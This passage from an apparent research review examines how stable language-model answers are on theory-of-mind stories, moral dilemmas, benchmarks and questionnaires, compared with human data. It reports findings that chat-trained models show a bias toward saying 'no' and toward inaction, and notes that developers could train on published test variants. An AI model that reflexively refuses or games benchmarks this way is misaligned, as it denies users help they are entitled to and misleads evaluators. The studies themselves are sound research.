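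The true-belief score of OpenAI's o1, by contrast, rose with effort. De Haan and colleagues note this exception and interpret the benchmark results as a whole as support for their view that reasoning makes models more robust. That interpretation is plausible for other tests in their comparison, including one that requires a model to answer every question of a given type about a conversation correctly. On these stories, though, some reasoning models scored higher on false-belief questions but lower on true-belief ones. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and the pattern may not hold for current ones.

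### What memorised items can explain

Contamination is one possible explanation for these results. The classic stories, and moral scenarios from published papers, were probably in the models' training text. Keller and Eisenmann say the same of the older theory-of-mind tests on which Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level. A model that had stored an item with its answer would do well on the original and give the same answer after a small edit that changed the meaning, as happened with both moral judgements and false beliefs.

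But memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Dillion and colleagues checked that GPT-3.5 hadn't memorised their scenarios, and Kosinski's stories were new when he gave them to GPT-3.5. The model did well on both sets but failed on altered versions. A model can learn that cutting off someone's beard is usually an insult without having seen the sentence about an elder's beard, and it can learn that characters in stories with misleading labels believe the label without having seen the story about Sam. These models seem to have learned the usual answer to a familiar kind of item.

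Changing the names and objects in a published test guards against contamination by preventing a model from repeating a stored answer, but the model may still give the usual answer when a change in wording makes it wrong. GPT-3.5 could answer Kosinski's new stories correctly and still say that Mark, who had just moved the cat himself, would think it was in the basket. An altered version in which the usual answer is wrong is a better safeguard. Researchers also need to give the altered version to people, as Schröder and colleagues did with their scenarios, because otherwise they might mistake a badly written story for a failure by the model.

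The protection lasts only until the altered items become familiar too. Ullman refused to supply a program for generating variations, because developers could train models on its output until the models had covered the possible cases without learning to reason about beliefs. He apologised in a footnote for probably having made the problem worse. The 2025 models may therefore have done well on most of the new stories because they reason better about beliefs, or because they had learned from Ullman's alterations and the many papers that discuss them. Using new objects and names doesn't show which explanation is right, for the same reason that it didn't in 2023.

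Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, avoided stories altogether and had models play repeated games against a computer opponent that adapts to them. In one game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, and the opponent is an employer who decides whether to inspect. Over 150 rounds, the opponent tries to predict how the player will react to its moves, so there is no fixed answer to remember. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less, averaging 18.5 points a round, but its average rose to 27.8, level with people, when it was prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing.

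Sohail and colleagues tested models at rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned to different depths. They renamed the moves J, Q and Z because models have habits about the usual names. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent and did better than people. It can't have done this by repeating the ending of a well-known story, so the result is evidence that at least this model could track an opponent's strategy.

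A good score in a game doesn't prove that a model has worked out what its opponent thinks. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to predict the employer's moves first, its earnings rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss, so the gain didn't come from a correct view of its opponent. Sohail and colleagues therefore also fit rival models of learning to the sequence of choices, to see whether a player reacts only to past rewards, to the opponent's past moves, or to the effect its own moves will have on the opponent.

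## How much of the instability comes from the scoring and from older models

Some of the instability in published results comes from how researchers score answers. First-token probabilities, for example, can change with the format of a prompt even when the model's written answer stays the same.

### The same answers under a different scorer

In September 2025, *Flaw or Artifact?* tested how much of the reported sensitivity disappears when a second model reads the answers. The researchers gave six sets of questions to seven models: four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They put each question into 12 templates. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels and requested reply format. The models always took the most probable token, so random sampling added no variation.

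For the multiple-choice sets, the researchers first scored the open models by the probabilities of the options. They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, and had it judge whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy by option probabilities ranged across templates from 25 per cent, which is what guessing would achieve, to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemini judged the written replies, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

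The researchers also checked whether the templates agreed on which models were best. For two templates, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two templates. With four models, identical rankings give 1, and one swap between neighbours gives 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates for the four open models.

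| Question set | By option probabilities | By a judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The improvement on ARC-Challenge is large. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the four models still depended heavily on the template. The paper also reports a figure of 0.90 for GPQA, but that includes the three closed models, and models of very different ability are easy to rank.

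On the mathematics questions, a rule-based program that simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones produced rankings as steady as the judge's. A judge therefore isn't always necessary, and rule-based scoring causes instability only when the rules are crude. The result didn't depend on the choice of judge either, because GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same figures on ARC-Challenge. Three students also checked 3,600 answers by hand, and their majority verdicts mostly matched the judge's.

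But the 12 templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* didn't change the wording of the questions or the order of the options, so its results apply mainly to instructions and layout. In the tests by Kamal and colleagues, the order of the options mattered far more than anything else.

The criticism also applies to some psychological studies more than others. Schwager and colleagues measured personality answers from token probabilities, so written answers might have been steadier. Oh and Demberg counted how often a model switched to a different moral scenario, and a more lenient reader of the text would have found most of the same switches.

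### Steady averages and unsteady answers

The students' verdicts also allow a stricter test. For each set, the students had judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table shows how often all 12 answers to a question got the same verdict, right or wrong.

| Question set | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
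| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories and film scripts) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, yet the model got one question in seven right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, this happened with nearly half the questions. *Flaw or Artifact?* takes the 73 per cent as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness, which is a fair description of the averages but not of individual answers. Even the 73 per cent may overstate how stable the answers are, because a model that gives several different wrong answers to a question is marked wrong each time.

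An average can stay steady because the changes cancel out. Suppose 14 per cent of a test's questions are toss-ups, which the model gets right half the time, independently under each new wording. The model's answers to the rest never change. The standard deviation of its score between wordings is then

√(0.14 × 0.25 / n)

where n is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions this is 0.6 percentage points, close to the figure for Gemma-2. With ten questions it is 6 points. A study that uses a single vignette, such as the Linda problem, has no average to protect it, and a new wording may simply reverse the result.

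Psychological scales often have about ten items, and some well-known experiments have only one scenario, so a steady benchmark score is weak evidence that their results are steady. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes each answer changes independently. If a new instruction makes a model answer every item more flatteringly, adding items will not remove the shift.

### Questions without a right answer

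A judge can recognise a correct answer in many phrasings, but an attitude question has no correct answer to compare with. If a model replies "agree a little" to one version of the question and "disagree a little" to another, no scoring method can turn these into the same answer.

A judge can still work out which option the model chose. This would prevent errors like the one in Marks and Vollberg's study, where a program sometimes took the wrong number from Grok 4.3's explanation as its rating. Without mistakes in reading the answers, any remaining instability would come from the model.

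Judges are also sensitive to wording, though. *MAWILE* (2026) tested three models as judges by showing them repeated items, both unchanged and with edits that kept the meaning the same. On the Search Arena dataset, Gemma 3 4B reversed 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of its verdicts when the items were unchanged, but 13.8 to 16.0 per cent after the edits. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model, reversed about 6 per cent of its verdicts after edits on another dataset, MT-Bench. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* agreed with people much more than these figures might suggest, but it was shown the correct answer. Researchers who use a judge on opinions should compare a sample of its labels with human ones under every version of the prompt.

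### Familiar wording in the answer options

Some researchers score a multiple-choice question by the probability a model gives to the full text of each option. This avoids the problem with single letters, but Janeiro, Videau and colleagues show in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) that it favours options phrased in familiar words.

One of their examples asks how to identify a mineral. A model with a billion parameters gave the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", a log-probability of −28.9 and "Weigh the mineral" −11.6, so the scoring program recorded a wrong answer. When the researchers replaced the correct option with the usual name for this procedure, "Streak test", its log-probability rose to −10.6 and it became the most probable option.

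To separate the effect of wording from that of knowledge, Janeiro and colleagues trained two small models on the same documents, one on the original English text and the other on a version machine-translated into Spanish and back. On ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, the first model scored 72.3 per cent and the second 70.0, although both had trained on essentially the same facts.

Their remedy, ParaEval, has another model write up to five paraphrases of every option. The score of option i is then that of its most probable version:

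sᵢ = max over j of log P(aᵢⱼ | q)

Here q is the question and aᵢⱼ is version j of the option. With this method the two models scored 70.4 and 70.3 per cent. The wrong options need paraphrases too. When the researchers paraphrased only the correct option, Llama 3.1 70B's score on ARC-Challenge rose from 66.2 to 72.4 per cent, but when they paraphrased all the options it rose only to 66.5.

Familiarity explains less in large models. Janeiro and colleagues compared English and Spanish scores for four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, and most of the gap between the languages usually remained under ParaEval. Part of what remained may be a real difference in knowledge, since the models' training did not cover both languages equally.

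ParaEval deliberately keeps only the best wording, so it can show that a model knows something in at least one form, but not whether the model answers consistently. Its main lesson for psychologists concerns studies like those of Kosinski and Ullman, who compared the probabilities of "chocolate" and "popcorn" as continuations of a story. One word may get the higher probability simply because it is more familiar, so researchers should also run each story with the two foods exchanged.

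### Rewording the question itself

Other tests keep the template and reword the question. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (October 2025) reported that rewording lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points. He tested Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 600 science questions from ARC, and each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased. The models wrote out their answers at temperature 0, so the drop doesn't come from scoring by option probabilities or from random sampling.

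This result is compatible with *Flaw or Artifact?*, which changed the text around the question but not the question itself. The result may still overstate over-sensitivity. Small models wrote the paraphrases, and Navarro Carranza found that some of them had added or lost information. Losing a detail makes a question harder to answer. He also suspects that the rigid answer format caused some of the errors. However, some answers changed from wrong to right, so more answers changed than the fall in accuracy suggests.

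In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to paraphrase the questions, and also tried typing errors, extra symbols around the prompt, and additions such as personas or emotional phrases. For each kind of change, the table gives the accuracy lost under the worst version, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

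| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Extra symbols | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by less than a point. GPT-5's score fell by nearly six points, but the test allowed it very little of the reasoning it was built to do. Psychologists can proofread their materials, so the losses from typing errors matter less to them than to ordinary users. Romanou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o may have replaced unusual wording in its paraphrases with plainer language that is easier for models. Paraphrases written by people could therefore lower scores more.

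They also report that changes to the prompt account for about half of the variance in correctness in most of the open models, and over a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are easy to misread. The total variance has one part due to differences between questions and another due to different results on the same question:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

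If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right under every prompt and the other ten right half the time, prompts account for 53 per cent of its variance. For a weaker model that always gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and gets the other ten right half the time, the share is 10 per cent. Both models have inconsistent results on ten questions, so a large share can simply mean that there are few questions the model always gets wrong. The reported shares are also upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs.

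### A paraphrase test of choices by 2026 models

Most of these tests use exam questions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a psychological experiment with its test, ProtectionBench, published in October. In one scenario, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in. The model has to say whether it would first lead the dog out or rescue the device. The researchers recorded which side faced the greater physical damage but did not treat either choice as morally correct.

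To check the effect of wording, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of their 285 scenarios once. Two other models rejected 23 of the new versions. The remaining 262 mostly gave the same facts in a different order or sentence structure. Four models then answered each one four times. The table shows how often the models put the person or animal first.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
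|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69% | 11.74% | −2.96 (−6.3 to 0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37% | 19.47% | 2.10 (−4.8 to 9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70% | 15.65% | −1.05 (−5.6 to 3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63% | 73.00% | −5.63 (−22.3 to 9.8) |

All the intervals include zero, so the check found no reliable shift. The results for DeepSeek and Kimi are fairly good evidence against a large average effect. The interval for Jev, a specialised model that only picks between options, is too wide to conclude much from. In ten further scenarios where the person or animal was in real danger, all four models protected them at least 95 per cent of the time, so the models were not simply ignoring the details.

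However, the check used only one paraphrase of each scenario, kept the two actions in their original order, and ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings. Li and colleagues say that it does not rule out effects from other rewordings. It also compared averages, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Individual choices often changed even without a paraphrase. When DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi answered the same original prompt four times, they changed their choice at least once on 35 to 38 per cent of the scenarios.

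More reasoning made these repeated choices steadier. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek switched sides on only about 10 per cent of the scenarios. Tosato and colleagues, however, had found that reasoning made scores on personality questionnaires vary more. One likely reason for the difference is that more reasoning led DeepSeek to choose the object in about 93 per cent of its answers, so fewer of them could conflict.

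### Whether newer models are steadier

If older models caused the instability, their answers should look unstable even with good scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* tested this on two models from 2023, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the first Mistral-7B. When a judge scored the answers, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 14.1 percentage points to 1.8 for Llama-2 and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral. The paper concludes that scoring had caused the instability all along, so newer models did not fix it. The result supports that conclusion for average scores on factual questions, but it doesn't show whether these older models' individual answers or opinions were stable.

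Evidence from 2026 doesn't show a simple trend either. Reasoning models handle many reworded false-belief stories well, and larger models tend to give steadier questionnaire answers, but both patterns have exceptions. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-4-E4B's replies changed about twice as much as those of the older Gemma-7B when they varied a prompt's tone, layout or structure. Among the closed models, GPT-5.4's replies changed less than half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6's. But these figures measure how similar two texts are in meaning, not whether the answer changed, so a model that adds an example to only one of two replies looks less stable even if its answer is the same. The study also used only 16 questions from each of six datasets.

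Tests that mark answers right or wrong show more clearly where current models fail. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (April 2026) measured how often five models answered both a question and its reformulation correctly. When the only change was to the passive voice, each model got both right at least 94 per cent of the time.

The models had more trouble when the logical form changed. For example, "if it rained, the street is wet" becomes "if the street is not wet, it did not rain". On questions like this, GPT-5.4-mini answered both versions correctly only 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 93.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 98.6 per cent for the reasoning model o4-mini. This change keeps the meaning but adds a step of reasoning, so some of GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistency may be ordinary difficulty with logic.

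The newest study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models, 16 of which were released after the researchers finished collecting the questions in July 2026. The test has 136 groups of four closely related prompts, such as requests to count objects in a picture or follow a simple rule. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try. But they passed an average of only 85.8 per cent of groups when passing required correct answers on all 16 tries, four for each prompt.

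That drop is smaller than it looks. If a model with 97 per cent accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 in a group right only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better than this, so their mistakes must have clustered in a minority of groups. A second model rated only 3 per cent of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct or defensible, so poor scoring was not the main cause of the failures.

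*Humanity's First Exam* tests more than rewording, because the correct answer sometimes changes between versions. The researchers also chose prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, and 58 per cent of the prompts include a picture. The percentages therefore can't show how often a current model would change its answer to a short moral story. Even so, the pattern means psychologists can't assume that instability is spread evenly across a test's items.

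Some 2026 models answer attitude questions very consistently when the prompt stays the same. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered two survey questions as simulated respondents, ten times for each respondent. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77. These runs used a low temperature of 0.2, which makes answers more likely to repeat, and they didn't test whether paraphrasing the prompt would change the answers.

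Nobody appears to have published a test of the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models on a psychological questionnaire or a set of vignettes in many equivalent wordings. The main ProtectionBench experiment included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Li and colleagues left both out of the paraphrase check. Until someone runs such a test, researchers who use these models will have to measure the effect of wording in their own studies.

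## Whether people's answers are any more stable

Unstable answers distinguish language models from people only if people's answers are steadier or change for different reasons. Psychologists and pollsters have known for decades that rewording a question can change people's answers.

### How steady people are

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of students how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. The second chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options are the same in both versions, but 72 per cent of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22 per cent of the second. Many Labs, a replication project with 36 samples, found the effect again in 2014 at about half its original size.

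Changing one word in a question can change people's answers. In 1940 Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether their country should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Among those with an opinion, 75 per cent would not allow the speeches but only 54 per cent would forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and again found a large gap. "Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so people may be responding to the tone of the word.

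These experiments compare separate groups, so they don't show how steady any one person is. For that, researchers have to ask the same people again. When people retake a Big Five personality inventory after a few weeks, their two scores on a trait typically correlate at about 0.8. Answers to single items are less repeatable. If answers to an item have a standard deviation of s across people and a retest correlation of r, one person's answers vary around their own average by about

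s√(1 − r)

With plausible values for a five-point item, such as s = 1.1 and r = 0.65, this comes to 0.65 points. Tosato and colleagues were troubled by standard deviations above 0.3 in the largest models, even though they had varied the wording or order of the questions, which a retest normally keeps the same. The comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think people answer such items more steadily than large models do.

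*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) examined how stable people's moral choices are. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 scenarios, six of which appeared every time. The researchers changed where the patients and their details appeared so that people were less likely to notice the repeats. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated scenario that went to the patient they chose more often, so it can't fall below 50 per cent. The table shows the results of the second study, which had 82 participants.

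| Pair of patients | How all the choices split | Average stability of one person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | At least 99% for one patient | 99.0–99.6% |
| Controversial pair 1 | 63% to 37% | 85.8% |
| Controversial pair 2 | 53% to 47% | 86.4% |
| Controversial pair 3 | 72% to 28% | 87.9% |

People's answers were almost perfectly consistent on the easy cases and less so on those they found difficult. Accidental choices explain little of this inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also repeats kidney scenarios within and between sessions, which can help distinguish momentary wavering from a lasting change of view.

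If each answer were an independent draw, a person asked four times about one of these controversial pairs would switch patients at least once about a third of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 switched at least once on 35 to 38 per cent of the ProtectionBench scenarios. Boerstler and colleagues chose their pairs to divide people, so the similar rates don't show that the models are as steady as people. But switching this often isn't enough to distinguish the models from people.

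### Survey wording and typing errors

A model's answers could be as unstable as people's but change in response to different things. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, all long since superseded. They altered questions from a large American opinion survey in five ways known to shift people's answers, including swapping "allow" for "forbid", reversing the order of the options, and inviting agreement with phrases such as "Wouldn't you agree". They also made three kinds of spelling change, which should not affect people's answers. They drew 50 answers from each model for each version of a question, at temperature 1.

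No model shifted its answers in the same direction as people on all five biases, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to some of the misspellings in the questions. Llama 2 70B, the most human-like model, still changed its answers in response to misspellings for three of the five biases.

The chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta had trained further on people's judgements of good responses, reacted less than the base models to the changes that sway people, but more to the misspellings. In settings where misspellings affected both versions of a model, the effect was on average 81 per cent larger in the chat version.

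The evidence about people is weaker than it looks, because Tjuatja and colleagues relied on earlier research instead of giving their altered questions to people. One pair of questions in their allow/forbid set differs by much more than one word. The first asks whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit, and the second asks whether it is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid. The harshest misspelling scrambles every letter of a word except the first and last, producing phrases such as "pvarite citziens". Research on reading suggests that people can work out such words, but it doesn't show that their opinions would stay the same.

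In later work on models that label documents, Camuffo and colleagues found that restructuring the clauses of a prompt moved a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. Synonyms moved them by only 3 points, which could have been chance. Rewording can shift people's answers by a similar amount, since the gap between "forbid" and "not allow" was 21 points in 1940. However, psychologists remember the forbid/allow experiment because its effect was so large, and most rewordings of a survey question probably matter less.

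People and models may also be unsteady on some of the same items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that a model's labels generally vary more between prompts when human coders disagree about the text. The pattern was statistically significant for six models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, though its strength and direction varied between models. People who are sure of an opinion are less swayed by a change in wording, and Tjuatja and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern in models. In seven of their nine models, uncertainty about the original question had no clear relation to how much the answers shifted.

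### The same moral dilemmas for people and models

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) collected new answers from people and models to the same dilemmas. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced.

Omission bias, one of the biases they studied, is well known in people. It is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In a meta-analysis of 21 samples, summarised in Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, the average effect was 0.80 standard deviations, although the individual findings were inconsistent.

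The first experiment used a representative sample of 285 Americans. It included 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models usually endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas, more so than people did, and were more altruistic than people in the group problems.

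404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. A researcher who used only one kind of problem would have found either that models are about as altruistic as people or that they are almost always altruistic.

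In many dilemmas, saying "no" also means doing nothing, so a habit of saying "no" can look like omission bias. Cheung and colleagues separated the two by reversing the question, so that "no" meant acting. In an invented example, someone is in a meeting when a roommate needs help, and a model answers each version of the question many times.

| Question | "Yes" | "No" | Answers in favour of staying |
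|---|---|---|---|
| Do you leave the meeting? | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Do you stay in the meeting? | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On average, the model favours staying 60 per cent of the time. The 20-point gap between the two rows comes from its tendency to say "no". To find out whether it favours staying because it prefers inaction, a researcher would also need a version in which staying requires an action, such as one where the person is already leaving.

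In the second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models were biased towards "no" and people were not. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception. A third experiment, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. 404 Media reports that the average difference between "yes" and "no" in this experiment was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. With a gap of 33.7 points, a model that recommends leaving the meeting half the time on average would do so about 67 per cent of the time under one wording and 33 per cent under the other.

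This is some of the best evidence that models are less steady than people, because both answered the same questions and the researchers preregistered the second and third experiments. But it concerns only one kind of change, and the same models might have reacted less than people to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

Cheung and colleagues then looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases strongly. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had trained on people's choices in experiments. Extra training therefore doesn't always produce the biases, and the architecture alone can't explain them, since all three versions share it. Cheung and colleagues conclude that training a model to be a chatbot is the likely cause, though they describe this only as "some evidence", which seems right for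 a comparison within one family of models. The comparison also can't identify which part of chatbot training is responsible.

### A follow-up with 13 models

Lee, Song and colleagues tested omission bias on a larger scale in *OMIT the Action* (October 2026), using 218 dilemmas with two versions each. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits to be asked, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other. The table gives results for eight of the 13 models.

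| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model that answered by tossing a coin would say "no" to both versions 25 per cent of the time, "yes" to both 25 per cent of the time, and favour the same outcome in both the other 50 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to both much less often than that, but when it was inconsistent, it nearly always did so by saying "no" to both. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash said "yes" to both more often than "no" to both, so not every model has the bias that Cheung and colleagues found.

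These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher had given conflicting answers, because they expected such cases to reveal the bias. The eight models in their main test gave double "no" answers to an average of 30 per cent of these dilemmas and about 17 per cent of a random sample from the full pool.

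Lee and colleagues argue that the bias is more than a surface effect of wording, but their design can't establish that. "No" always means inaction in their questions, so a bias toward the word "no" would produce the same result as a bias toward inaction. They also tested no people, so their figures can't show whether the models were less consistent than humans would have been.

The models had to answer with a single word in the main test. When Lee and colleagues let them reason step by step first, the average rate of double "no" answers fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Half of that drop was offset by a rise in double "yes" answers from 6 to 14 per cent, so the share of consistent answers rose only from 64 to 72 per cent. Asking a model to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the rate of double "no" answers to 40 per cent.

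### Indecision over a kidney

People can also decline to make a hard choice. In the kidney study that Fetzer described, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues examined whether models do this too. They took 14 pairs of patients, differing in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, from an earlier study of people. Each model went through the pairs 60 times at temperature 1, in the same order as the human participants and with its earlier answers still in the conversation. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all since superseded.

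Across the 14 pairs, 17.3 per cent of people's choices went to the less popular patient. For the eight models with reported figures, the share ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but still much less than people. The researchers also replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". The wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still rarely chose an undecided option.

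This weakens the defence that a model whose answers change may simply be indifferent, as LLaMA3.1-70B may have been in some of Oh and Demberg's dilemmas. The models in the kidney study could express indifference but seldom did. The two studies used different models, though, so LLaMA3.1-70B might still have expressed indifference if given the option.

The results need not conflict with those of Cheung and colleagues, whose models preferred to do nothing. One might expect a model with a strong omission bias to choose the coin, since Hosseini suggests, in Fetzer's account, that people choose it to avoid responsibility for the outcome. But the kidney question has no default that inaction would preserve, and nobody can answer it with "no", so a habit of saying "no" would not affect the answer.

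Dickerson and colleagues also tried to train four smaller open models to express indecision, using 30 choices from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more from each. When flipping a coin was an option, training raised the accuracy of Qwen-3-14B from 45 to 66 per cent, about the same as conventional statistical models trained on the same data. In more than 60 per cent of the cases where the trained models flipped a coin, the person had picked a patient. The models also missed more than three quarters of people's coin flips. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since a person who finds a choice difficult might flip a coin one day and pick a patient the next.

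### What makes a comparison fair

To compare people with models, researchers need to give both the same materials, including any changes that seem too trivial to affect people. Tjuatja and colleagues recount that Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick found that models did surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions, and assumed that people would not. When Webson and Pavlick later tested people, they found that this assumption was wrong. People would probably ignore a switch from numbers to letters in the answer options, but the study by Schwager and colleagues can't confirm this.

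Memory can make people look steadier than they are. Someone who remembers choosing Patient A last week may choose A again to be consistent, and someone retaking a personality inventory may do the same with their earlier answers. A model in a new conversation has no such memory. Boerstler and colleagues reduced the problem by rearranging the repeated scenarios, and Tversky and Kahneman avoided it by showing each version of their problem to a different group. Starting a new conversation for each version closely matches Tversky and Kahneman's method. Keeping the earlier questions in the prompt is closer to testing one person repeatedly, though the model, unlike a person, can consult an exact record of its answers.

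Repeated answers from one model are also not a sample of people, a problem that already affected the factor analyses of personality questionnaires. Suppose person i chooses Patient A with probability pᵢ, and the average of these probabilities is P. The variance of a single answer from a randomly chosen person is then

P(1 − P) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The first term on the right is people's inconsistency with themselves, and the second is their disagreement with one another. For the controversial pair that split people 53 to 47, the figures from Boerstler and colleagues imply that inconsistency accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the variance and disagreement for the other 60. If everyone had answered by tossing a slightly weighted coin, average stability would have been about 60 per cent, but it was 86.

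When a researcher samples one model repeatedly with the same prompt, all the variation is within a single respondent. A model that chose Patient A in 53 per cent of its runs would match the human population on this pair but would be far less consistent than a typical person. A model that always chose A would not match the population, though it would resemble the many people who rarely change their minds. Although 17.3 per cent of human choices went to the less popular patient, this doesn't show that any one person is less decided than a model, because much of that figure may come from disagreement between people. The coin-flip results are better evidence, since each person and each run of a model had the same option to decline to choose.

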